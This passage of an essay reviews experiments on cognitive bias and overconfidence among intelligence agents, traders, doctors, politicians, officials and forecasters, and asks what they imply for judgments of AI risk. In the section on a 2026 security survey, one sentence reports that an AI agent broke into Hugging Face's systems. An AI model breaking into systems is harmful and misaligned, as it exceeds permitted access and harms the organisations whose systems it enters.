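In a few experiments, professionals were more biased than students. In 2014, Valerie Reyna and colleagues gave 36 US intelligence agents and 63 college students 30 choices between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes worded as gains or as losses. The wording changed the agents' choices more than the students', and the agents were more confident. A third group, adults who had left college but otherwise resembled the students, fell in between.

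Reyna's explanation is that experienced people rely more on the gist of a choice. If one option saves some people for certain and the other might save nobody, the gist favours the safe option, even when both save the same number on average. If the wording is about deaths, the gist favours the gamble, which offers a chance that nobody dies. When her team changed the problems to encourage students to rely on the gist, they became as biased as the agents. Agents rarely get exact probabilities at work, so relying on the gist may serve them well there, even though it produces inconsistent answers in this test.

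Michael Haigh and John List found something similar among traders. In their 2005 experiment, 54 professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students could bet up to 100 units in each of nine rounds. A bet lost with probability 2/3 and otherwise won two and a half times its amount, so each unit bet earned an average profit of 1/6 of a unit. Some people saw the result of each round before choosing their next bet. Others had to set their bets for three rounds at a time, which hid some of the individual losses.

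Students bet about 51 units when they saw every result and 62 when they saw results in groups of three. Traders bet about 45 when they saw every result and 75 when they saw them in groups. The bet was equally good either way, so how often people saw results shouldn't have mattered. It changed the traders' bets more, which means they were more biased. But averaged over both conditions, the traders bet about 60 units and the students 57, so the traders were slightly closer to the 100 that would earn the most on average.

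Remembering earlier cases can also mislead people. In another experiment from Berthet's review, hospital residents rated the diagnoses in six cases and then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Half of the new cases resembled earlier ones but had a different cause. Second-year residents did worse on these because they tended to repeat the diagnosis they had just seen.

### Professionals who did better

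List had earlier found the opposite in another market when he studied the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you own it. At a sports-card show in Florida, he gave each of 74 dealers and 74 visitors one of two collectibles at random, then offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half of them should have accepted. About 45% of the dealers did, compared with 23% of the visitors.

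The visitors who rarely traded cards accounted for this gap. Only about 7% of them swapped, while those who traded often were as willing to swap as the dealers. People who don't get attached to their possessions may be more likely to become traders, so List ran another experiment to separate this selection effect from learning. He concluded in 2003 that market experience itself reduced the bias.

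The dealers had to exchange one collectible for another, which they do all day, and they quickly learn whether they got a good deal. The Chicago traders, by contrast, played an unfamiliar betting game. This may explain why market experience helped the dealers but not the traders.

National risk analysts do work closer to judging AI risk, since they estimate the probability and impact of rare disasters such as floods, pandemics and wars. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested 71 people who had contributed to one European country's national risk assessment and 118 students on risk-related master's courses. They kept the data of 116 students and 56 analysts, who made up more than half of all such analysts in the country.

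The test measured how people check a hypothesis. Some of its questions came from the psychologist Peter Wason's card task. In the classic version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to check is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the A and the 7 could prove the rule false, but many people turn over the A and the 4, even though the 4 can't disprove it. Each person's score was the share of their answers that favored confirming evidence. Half of the scales were about national risks, and the others were about unrelated topics.

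Heerma van Voss and colleagues expected analysts to do better than students only on the questions about risk, but the analysts did better on both kinds of question. The difference between analysts and students accounted for about 13% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared 0.133). This is a substantial effect, but the analysts were still biased, with an average score of at least 0.35 on both kinds of question.

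It is less clear why the analysts did better. They were 43 years old on average and the students were 23, and 47% of the analysts already knew about cognitive biases, compared with 10% of the students. The analysts' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for such differences, but adjusting for age and work experience is not very informative when the two groups barely overlap in either. A ministry had also chosen the analysts, perhaps partly for their careful reasoning. They spent only 27% of their working hours on risk analysis, and their advantage was no larger on questions about risk, so practice at that job may not be the main cause.

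Everyone then received about 40 minutes of training, consisting of a scripted lecture on biases and then a group exercise called Carter Racing. In this business case, based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, a racing team has to decide whether to compete in cold weather after several engine failures. People typically look only at the races in which the engine failed and forget to ask about the races in which it didn't. Confirmation bias had fallen by a similar amount in both groups on a second test straight after the training.

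Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because no group took both tests without the training. It didn't come from the second set of questions being easier, because half the participants took the two sets in the opposite order. The participants weren't tested again later, so we don't know whether the effect lasted or whether the analysts' next risk estimates were any better. But the training is cheap enough that a government could try it on some of its analysts and compare their forecasts with those of the rest.

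### How well experts see their own bias

The risk analysts had no such advantage on the bias blind spot. On a scale from −6 to 6, where a positive score means people think they are less biased than the average person, analysts and students both averaged about 1. These scores were unrelated to how much confirmation bias people showed. Training reduced the blind spot slightly, but people whose blind spot shrank didn't improve more than others on the confirmation bias test. An expert's belief that she is less biased than most people is therefore very weak evidence that she is.

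Forensic psychologists, who evaluate defendants and parents for the courts, have a professional duty to be objective. Neal and Pronin (2019), in *Survey & Experimental Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Psychologists' Judgments*, surveyed 84 of them. On average, they said that bias influenced 33% of their own work and 44% of their colleagues'. The gap was no smaller among those with more experience, who also saw procedures for reducing bias as more of a threat to their field. Since Neal and Pronin recruited the psychologists at training workshops, some may have been right to think themselves less biased than most of the profession.

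Neal and Pronin also tested whether forensic psychologists were biased. They gave a case description to 118 psychologists, drawn at random from a national list, and asked for a likely diagnosis. The psychologists could then choose one more piece of information, and 93% chose the one that could support their diagnosis over the one that could count against it. In another experiment, 128 psychologists made three such choices, and 90%, 87% and 82% chose the supporting information. The order of the symptoms also changed how often psychologists settled on each diagnosis. One version of the case began with signs of antisocial personality disorder and the other with heavy drinking, but the symptoms were identical.

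Only 17% of the psychologists whom Neal and Pronin approached took part in each experiment. There was also no lay comparison group, so laypeople might have done as badly or worse. Psychologists who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, were less likely to choose supporting information, and each extra correct answer roughly halved the odds.

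In *Tess Neal Examines the Nature—and Limits—of Expertise* (Association for Psychological Science), Neal calls the evidence that experts are more objective than other people "mixed at best". She has also found that laypeople tend to believe expertise protects against bias, so they may not check an expert's reasoning when they should.

### What vignettes can and can't show

Berthet reviewed 79 articles on management, finance, medicine and law and concluded that professionals in all four fields are prone to bias, most commonly overconfidence. He rates the evidence in finance highest because it comes largely from records of real trades. One analysis of about 66,000 households found that those who traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the average household earned 16.4%. He rates the evidence in medicine and law as middling because most of it comes from vignettes. Management has some evidence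 of each kind.

This grading leaves a gap, because most of the financial research is about private investors. Berthet notes that professional investors show the same biases to a lesser extent. Medical research has a similar gap. In a review of 213 studies of bias in medical decisions, only 34% tested medical staff, and 77% used vignettes. The review's findings on framing were less consistent than the famous examples suggest. Of 72 framing studies, 28 found an effect, 28 found it only in part of their sample, and 16 found none.

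Vignettes are good at identifying causes. When an experimenter gives participants the same case and randomly assigns each a dice roll, only the dice can explain a systematic difference in their sentences. Records of real cases rarely allow such a conclusion. A study of Israeli parole hearings reported that judges became harsher as a session went on and more lenient after a food break, but critics replied that the order of the cases was not random.

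Reviewing professional mistakes after the fact is also a poor way to identify bias, because the reviewer knows how each case ended. In a study that Berthet describes, 37 physicians read eight cases and listed the biases they saw. They named 3.45 biases on average when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a right one. The same problem affects anyone who blames a failed forecast on the forecaster's biases.

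Vignettes can't show how often the same errors occur at work. A wrong answer on paper harms nobody, so professionals may put in less effort than they would with a real patient or defendant. They also answer without the colleagues, records, guidelines and software that might catch a mistake. Berthet reports that about 90% of judges fail Wason's card task, but this doesn't mean that they ignore contrary evidence in court.

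Real decisions are not always better than experimental ones, though. In a 1975 study of bail, judges given fictitious cases based their answers on relevant facts such as the defendant's criminal record. Judges in real hearings relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A prosecutor may know things that a written case leaves out, but the fictitious cases clearly gave a misleading picture of how judges set bail.

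The artificial conditions of a vignette are much the same as those of a survey on AI risk. An AI researcher who is surveyed about the chance of a catastrophe usually answers alone and with little time for each question. The artificiality is therefore less of a drawback for AI risk, and vignette results may be a better guide to a researcher's survey answers than to her work in the laboratory.

Publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, is harder to allow for. Hefter's comparison of 19 specialists with 11 residents would have been statistically significant only if *d* was at least about 0.64. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published gaps from studies of that size will look large even when the true gap is small. Findings that professionals do worse than students may also be easier to publish because they are surprising.

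Showing that professionals are just as biased as laypeople also requires a large sample, because a small experiment will usually miss a real difference. Suppose each participant sees one of two wordings, and the framing effect is 0.3 standard deviations smaller in professionals than in laypeople. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, an experimenter would need about 350 people for each combination of group and wording, or about 700 professionals. McNeil tested several hundred doctors, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested several hundred philosophers. Most of the other experiments had fewer than 150 professionals.

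## Experiments on politicians, officials and the public

Politicians and officials will decide what governments do about AI risk, and they may not reason like the doctors, judges and intelligence agents in those experiments. They might be more careful than ordinary citizens because they make decisions for a living, or less careful because elections reward confidence and party loyalty. Researchers have tested this by giving decision-makers and members of the public the same tasks.

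### Four tasks for members of parliament

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, compared sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel with representative samples of citizens. About 155 politicians did the framing task, and roughly 340 to 380 did each of the others. The politicians answered during interviews and the citizens online. These results come from the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

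| Task | Measure | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, worded as lives saved | Chose the gamble | 41% | 36% |
| Disease, worded as deaths | Chose the gamble | 80% | 71% |
| Failing loan programme | Voted to extend it | 84% | 71% |
| Two economic plans | Chose the one labelled as current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Community centre | Average sum worth waiting for | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

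In the disease task, people chose between a certain outcome and a gamble that would save the same number of lives on average. Switching the wording from lives saved to deaths raised the share choosing the gamble by 39 percentage points among politicians and 35 among citizens. With so few politicians, chance could easily explain the four-point difference between the groups.

The loan task was about the sunk cost error, which is spending more on a project because of money that can't be recovered. Participants read that a government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and was either $50 million or $200 million short of recovering it. The department in charge wanted another $100 million, which it projected would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Politicians were more willing to agree, and Sheffer and colleagues concluded that they are more inclined to escalate their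 commitment when facing sunk costs.

The task doesn't really support that conclusion. Anyone who believed the projection should have voted yes, because the government would spend $100 million and get back $150 million or $300 million. Politicians may have trusted the department more. After the small loss, 86% of politicians voted to extend the programme, compared with 81% after the large one, a difference that could be due to chance. If the lost money was driving the votes, we might expect more support after the larger loss. Nobody saw a version without a loss, which would have been the obvious comparison.

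The task with two economic plans provides better evidence of bias. One plan offered 3% growth with a 3% budget deficit, and the other offered 5% of each. The experimenters varied which plan they described as current policy. If the label made no difference, the share of people choosing the "current" plan would average 50% across the two versions. Politicians and citizens both chose it well over 50% of the time. The share was slightly higher among politicians, but this was mostly due to the 74 Canadian politicians, and in Belgium there was no gap between the two groups.

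The last task asked whether people would rather have $10 million for a community centre in six months or a larger sum after two years. Politicians and citizens were about equally patient. The averages in the table leave out the roughly 30% of politicians and 50% of citizens who gave inconsistent answers, such as choosing to wait for $14 million but not for $17 million. Politicians were clearly more consistent, though being in an interview may have kept them more attentive.

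Politicians are older than the average citizen and more often male, but comparing them with citizens of similar age and the same sex made little difference to the results. In the loan task, half the participants read that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote, but this made no reliable difference to the politicians' choices.

### How often elites and the public differ

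In a 2022 meta-analysis, Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, examined whether elites and the public usually respond alike. He collected studies in which researchers had run the same randomised experiment on both groups. The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar people. The public samples included both representative samples and groups that were easier to recruit.

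Kertzer compared how much each treatment changed the two groups' answers. For example, if a warning about casualties lowers support for a war by 10 points among citizens and 6 points among officials, the gap for that treatment is 4 points, regardless of how much the groups' initial support differed. In 162 such comparisons from 26 studies, the groups differed significantly in 39 (24%), when chance alone would produce about 8. After he corrected for the number of tests, 19 differences (12%) were still significant.

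Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and the public make decisions, and he thinks they also misunderstand why the two groups' opinions differ. In American foreign policy surveys from 1975 to 2018, the correlation between elite and public opinion across questions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When he adjusted for demographic differences between the groups, the range was 0.76 to 0.90. A retired general may therefore disagree with the average citizen about a treaty partly because he is an older, educated man, and not only because of what he learned in the army.

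Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) took this to mean that elites argue from their class and demographic biases instead of their expertise. That conclusion is too strong, because opinions can vary with age and education without being biased.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, got the same main result but found significant differences between the groups in a larger share of the comparisons. They removed 23 comparisons that they thought didn't belong, such as placebo treatments, and combined similar ones from the same study. Of the remaining 90 comparisons, 36% showed a significant difference, or 23% after the correction. The average gap, weighted toward the more precise estimates, barely changed.

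Their main objection is that most of the treatments may not have worked on anybody. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. If a treatment affects neither group, we learn very little about whether they reason alike. Among the treatments that did affect elites, 63% affected the two groups differently, but that figure is probably too high because many elite samples were small and significant effects in small samples tend to be inflated.

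Guntermann and Lenz's results favour Kertzer's view when it comes to classic biases. Of the 24 treatments they classed as tests of well-established psychological biases, 5 had different effects on elites and the public, compared with 27 of the other 66. Both counts are from before the correction for multiple tests.

Sheffer's and Kertzer's results mostly agree, though their conclusions sound opposed. By Kertzer's measure, Sheffer's politicians and citizens hardly differed, because the wording of the disease task and the label on the economic plans influenced both groups by similar amounts. The 13-point gap in the loan task is only a difference in how often each group said yes, which Kertzer's method doesn't count. *In a League of Their Own*, which compares Dutch local politicians with students, lists Sheffer's study among those that found no gap. The loan task doesn't show that politicians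 are more prone to the sunk-cost error, and only that finding would make Sheffer's results conflict with Kertzer's.

### Reading evidence about policy

Officials and politicians also have to judge evidence on policies they feel strongly about. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development, which ran the country's foreign aid. They showed most of the staff the numbers from Kahan's skin cream table, relabelled as a study of the minimum wage, and asked whether raising the minimum wage had made the incomes of the poorest 40% rise or fall.

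When the table was about a skin cream, 65% of staff read it correctly, but only 45% did when it was about the minimum wage. That is worse than guessing, which is possible because the usual shortcuts for reading this table lead to the wrong answer. Economists did better overall, but their accuracy showed no sign of falling less when the subject was the minimum wage. Staff who worked on poverty had no advantage.

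The errors were partly related to the staff's political views. When the table showed incomes falling, the staff most in favour of equal incomes were about 6 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than those with neutral views. When it showed incomes rising, the staff most in favour of larger income differences were about 7 points less likely to read it correctly. Neither pattern appeared with the skin cream.

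These effects are too small to explain the whole 20-point drop. The minimum wage passage was also more complicated. It mentioned, for example, that businesses could move their capital between districts but few people could move between them. Some staff may have failed to follow it, or answered from what they already knew about economics.

Banuri and colleagues also gave the staff a version of the disease task. Of the staff, 22% chose the gamble when the wording was about people saved and 65% when it was about deaths. The 43-point gap is close to the 50 points Tversky and Kahneman found in students. However, the experiment had no lay group for comparison, and the wording about people saved left out the fact that everyone else would die.

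Discussing a problem may reduce some of these errors. At a staff retreat, 81 of the department's economists answered both kinds of question alone in the morning, and most answered again in pairs that afternoon. Accuracy on the minimum wage table rose by 12%, though a second attempt might have helped even without discussion. The framing effect didn't shrink. Banuri and colleagues suggest that discussion works when one person can show the other the right answer. Neither person can do that in the disease task, because neither option is wrong.

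Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information*, found that both politicians and members of the public tended to interpret policy information in line with their existing views. When politicians had to justify their evaluations, they relied even more on those views and less on the information, which made mistakes more likely. They were also more resistant than the public to having their bias corrected in this way. Politicians get a lot of practice at defending positions, so a request for reasons may prompt them to argue their case instead of checking it.

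In five experiments, Curtis Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power, so politicians aren't more partisan than everyone else in every way.

*The Expertise Curse* (Pereira and Öhberg, 2021) found that Swedish politicians with more expertise in a policy area were more likely to dismiss appeals from voters who disagreed with them, whichever side the politicians were on. Pereira and Öhberg argue that expertise makes politicians more confident in their own positions. An expert may be right to dismiss a badly informed voter, so this is not necessarily a bias. But it would be harmful if a politician who specialised in technology dismissed a sound warning about AI in the same way.

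### How sure national security officials are

Most of these experiments reveal inconsistency but provide little evidence of how often decision-makers are right about the world. Some surveys can check their beliefs against facts. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared what American foreign policy elites thought the public wanted with what the public said it wanted. Across seven pairs of surveys, elites systematically overestimated how isolationist the public was.

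The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested a much wider range of beliefs in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). His participants were 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges and military schools, from more than forty countries allied to or working with NATO. Each participant assessed 30 to 40 statements, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined", and estimated the chance that each was true. Most of the statements were about present facts, so Friedman could score the answers immediately.

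The officials were far too confident. Statements they called 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they called 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups tested were overconfident.

Their average Brier score was 0.280, and about two-thirds of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always saying 50%. They did know something, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. An official who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time has an expected score of

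0.57 × 0.43 + (0.90 − 0.57)² ≈ 0.245 + 0.109 = 0.354

If she said 57% instead, she would score 0.245.

Friedman also gave one of the surveys to 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were about as overconfident as the officials. When either group said 80%, it was right 55% of the time. At 95%, the Mechanical Turk group was right 55% of the time and the officials 62%. The officials' careers had therefore not made them much better calibrated, even in their own field.

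Ordinary volunteers in a large forecasting tournament did much better: 85% of the forecasts they made with 95% confidence came true. But they answered different questions, and calibration depends heavily on which questions are asked. Almost anyone will look overconfident on a survey full of surprising facts.

The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman showed some of them a statement and others its opposite. For example, half saw the claim that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half saw the claim that ISIS had killed more. The average probabilities from the two groups should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them. Because Friedman assigned the versions at random, an unlucky choice of facts can't explain this result.

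Brief training helped a little. Before starting, 689 officials spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been, and 643 others did not get this training. The trained officials scored 0.274, which was better than the others' 0.291 by about a quarter of the usual spread between individuals. Nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers. Their estimates were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 for the untrained officials.

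This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Each person took only one survey, so Friedman couldn't test whether the effect lasted.

He advises officials to treat things that seem likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and things that seem unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%. That would have worked well in his survey, where statements that seemed unlikely were often true, but it would be bad advice for rare events. An official who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 1% shouldn't raise it to 40% because officials tend to be overconfident.

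Friedman describes his results as a test of officials' intuitions. As with the vignettes, these may differ from the judgments officials make at work. He cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the unit's analysts were underconfident. But he points out that leaders often decide quickly and on instinct, as senior members of the George W. Bush administration did when they assumed that Iraq would be easy to stabilise.

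### What national security practitioners think about AI

In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarises the main findings. The respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and people now serving in the US government, and 93% had worked on AI policy in some way.

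Most respondents expected AI systems with roughly human-level general ability within a few years, and systems well beyond human ability soon afterwards. Over half said that the risk of humans losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, was at or above the level they considered acceptable. Seventy percent said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons being developed. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found more agreement on this in the survey than in most of her conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

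The survey can't show whether the opinions it recorded are biased, because there is no true value yet to compare them with. The disagreement between security officials and biologists could mean that the officials exaggerate threats, that the biologists underestimate them, or that the two groups are thinking of different kinds of attacker.

The finding about acceptable risk is also hard to interpret, because it depends on both how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% but would accept only 0.01% gives the same answer as someone who puts it at 30% and would accept 5%.

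The answers may also depend on who took part and when. People who work on AI policy may have chosen to do so because they were already worried about AI. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, starting shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a powerful new model, and closing just before the news that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same people might have answered differently a month later, possibly with good reason.

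The experiments by Sheffer, Banuri, Christensen and Moynihan, and Friedman were about diseases, public spending, wages and world affairs, not AI risk, so applying their results to AI risk is an inference. A direct test wouldn't be hard to add to a survey like IST's. Researchers could ask a random half of the officials for the probability that humans will lose control of AI within ten years, and the other half for the probability that they won't. If the two averages added up to well over 100%, that would be evidence of bias, even though nobody knows the true probability.

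## Scored forecasts in politics, medicine and social science

To measure how often experts are right about real events, researchers need forecasters to state probabilities in advance, and then have to wait for the outcomes. Weather services have kept records of forecasts and outcomes for decades, and these show that some experts judge uncertainty very well.

### Rain and pneumonia

Weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best calibrated professionals that researchers have studied. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, attribute this to the habit of making explicit predictions and revising them in response to quick, clear feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether it rained, and gets hundreds of such results a year.

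Doctors did much worse at judging the chance of pneumonia. In a 1981 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead had doctors at a clinic estimate it for more than 1,500 patients with coughs, then compared the estimates with chest X-rays. Even among the patients the doctors thought very likely to have pneumonia, fewer than a quarter had it.

In ordinary practice a doctor gets much weaker feedback than a weather forecaster. She doesn't X-ray everyone who coughs, and most patients recover whether or not her estimate was right. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) points out that doctors whose patients get better are unlikely to question their forecasts. But the doctors also had far more room to overestimate than to underestimate, because only a few percent of the coughing patients had pneumonia. Doctors also have a reason to err on the high side,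 since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. The contrast between doctors and weather forecasters fits Kahneman and Klein's account of how experts learn, but doesn't prove it.

### Tetlock's political experts

Political experts rarely get feedback as clear as a weather forecaster's. The best-known study of them is Philip Tetlock's, which Kahneman and Klein relied on. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts on subjects inside and outside their specialities, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*.

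Most questions offered three possible outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, one question in *Expert Political Judgment* was whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Other accounts of the same study mention only about 28,000 predictions, probably because they count the three ratings for each question as one prediction.

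Tetlock compared the experts with several simple rules. One gave all three outcomes the same chance, as random guessing would on average. Others predicted that things would go on as before. Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than both the experts and the simple rules.

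The average expert in Tetlock's study did slightly better than random guessing, although many people remember the study as proof that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. The questions also helped the random guesses. As Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they offered only sensible answers, so a random guess could not predict growth of a million percent. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), objected that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would consider too easy. On Caplan's reading, the study shows that experts are overconfident about matters they still debate, but it can't show that they are wrong about matters they have settled. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this was a fine hypothesis and that he hoped somebody would test it.

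The popular summary is also misleading about laypeople, as is Kahneman and Klein's comparison of the experts with untrained newspaper readers. In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, reviewed the evidence on experts and skilled forecasters in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. Leech later went back to Tetlock's book and found that the "dilettantes" in its main comparison had PhDs and were forecasting outside their precise area. Berkeley undergraduates, the closest group to laypeople in the study, did far worse than the experts. Tetlock's results therefore suggest that a specialist in Russian politics forecasts Russian politics about as well as a specialist in something else who follows the news, but not that a layperson would do as well.

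The experts also had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part and there were no public winners or losers. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues stress that the study was not designed to bring out people's best performance.

Qualifications, political ideology and access to secret information made no difference to accuracy, but thinking style did. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms to divide the experts into "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who drew on many. Hedgehogs often said that something was certain or impossible, and as a group they did clearly worse than chance. Foxes did better than chance and sometimes better than rules that predicted more of the same. The two groups overlapped, so an expert's thinking style is only a rough guide to accuracy.

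Experts with a strong need for definite answers exaggerated their accuracy most on long-range forecasts within their own speciality. They were also reluctant to admit mistakes. Forecasters whose prediction fails can say that the event nearly happened, or that it will still happen one day. Someone who predicts an AI catastrophe without giving a date can use the second excuse for decades.

Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs but were easier to push into breaking a basic rule of probability. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that Tetlock could get more foxes than hedgehogs to give a set of competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. They also note that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was close to the average of the foxes', so a person who consults an optimistic hedgehog and a pessimistic one may end up with a reasonable estimate. This works only if the two are wrong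 by similar amounts in opposite directions, which nobody can check until the outcome is known.

### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament among five research teams. The questions covered topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its best methods put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure makes the methods look better than they were, because it includes the last days before a question closed, when the answer was often nearly known. But the other teams had the same advantage, and the project's forecasts were about 40% more accurate than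 theirs.

Each year the project took the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, named them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. In the second year there were five teams of 12. The superforecasters' scores improved, although some psychologists had expected them to fall back toward the average, as they would have if the first year's results had been mostly luck.

This is good evidence that forecasting skill exists, but it doesn't show how much of it the superforecasters had to begin with. They were also given a flattering title and excellent teammates, either of which could have improved their scores. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving ordinary forecasters an encouraging label to test its effect.

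*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis (2015)* examined which traits went with accuracy among 743 of the project's participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. Accurate forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded. The volunteers as a group were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so the findings may not carry over to the general public. In 2021 Ville Satopää and colleagues estimated that superforecasters did better mainly because their forecasts contained less random error, and that lower bias played a smaller part. If so, a test for cognitive biases would be a poor way to identify superforecasters.

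The project also measured how much its methods helped, using random assignment to test training and teamwork. Training in how to avoid biases and reason about probability improved accuracy by about 10%. Working in teams or prediction markets, instead of alone, added roughly another 10%. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about 10% of the project's lead over the other teams. The largest gain, 35%, came from replacing a plain average of the forecasts with a better formula.

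The formula moved the average away from 50%. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that raises the odds to 3 to 1. Each of them says 75%, so their average is 75% too. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 9 to 1, which is 90%. A common way to make this correction is to replace the average forecast *p* with

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

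where *a* is greater than 1. If *a* is 2, then 75% becomes 90%, as it should. But if both forecasters had read the same newspaper story, 75% was right all along and the formula makes it overconfident.

The Good Judgment Project could choose its formula well because it had the outcomes of many earlier questions to test the formula on. Nobody has such outcomes for AI catastrophes, and the choice of formula can change the forecast a great deal. Setting *a* to 2, for example, turns an average forecast of 5% into about 0.3%.

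### The claim about intelligence analysts

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. Tetlock's team later repeated this in print, and it became the best-known claim about superforecasters.

Leech and Yagudin traced the evidence to a study by the tournament's IARPA manager, Seth Goldstein, and his colleagues. The analysts used a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

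That method used forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records, then moved the combined forecast further from 50%. The analysts' forecasts were not weighted or adjusted in this way. Goldstein found that the analysts' market and a market of the project's volunteers were about equally accurate. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% gap therefore probably came from the way the project combined its forecasts. The analysts might have closed it if someone had combined theirs in the same way.

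The company that grew out of the project accepts most of this. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work there, wrote in reply that the company has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, or a superforecasters' market with the analysts' market. They could offer only the indirect argument that, in the following year, a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts.

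The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialties. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the rouble. The study may therefore be weak evidence of how superforecasters compare with specialists forecasting in their own fields.

A fair test would compare a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts and combine each group's answers in the same way. Leech and Yagudin found only one such comparison, an unpublished extension of a study of disease forecasts, in which the skilled forecasters did about 3% better. In the best published study they found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. They thought that looking for researchers who enjoy forecasting might work better than relying on generalists for complex subjects such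 as machine learning, but they gave this only a 40% chance of being right.

Researchers disagree about whether the analysts' prediction market was more accurate than the agencies' ordinary reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) concluded in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* that it was. The reports used phrases such as "likely", so Stastny and Lehner had five other analysts read the reports and turn the phrases into probabilities. Mandel (2019) replied in *Too soon to tell* that these readers may have let their own opinions influence the probabilities. The readers whose own forecasts were most accurate also produced the most accurate probabilities from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. The reports may therefore have scored badly because some of the readers were bad forecasters, though five people are too few to prove it.

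### Analysts who put numbers in their reports

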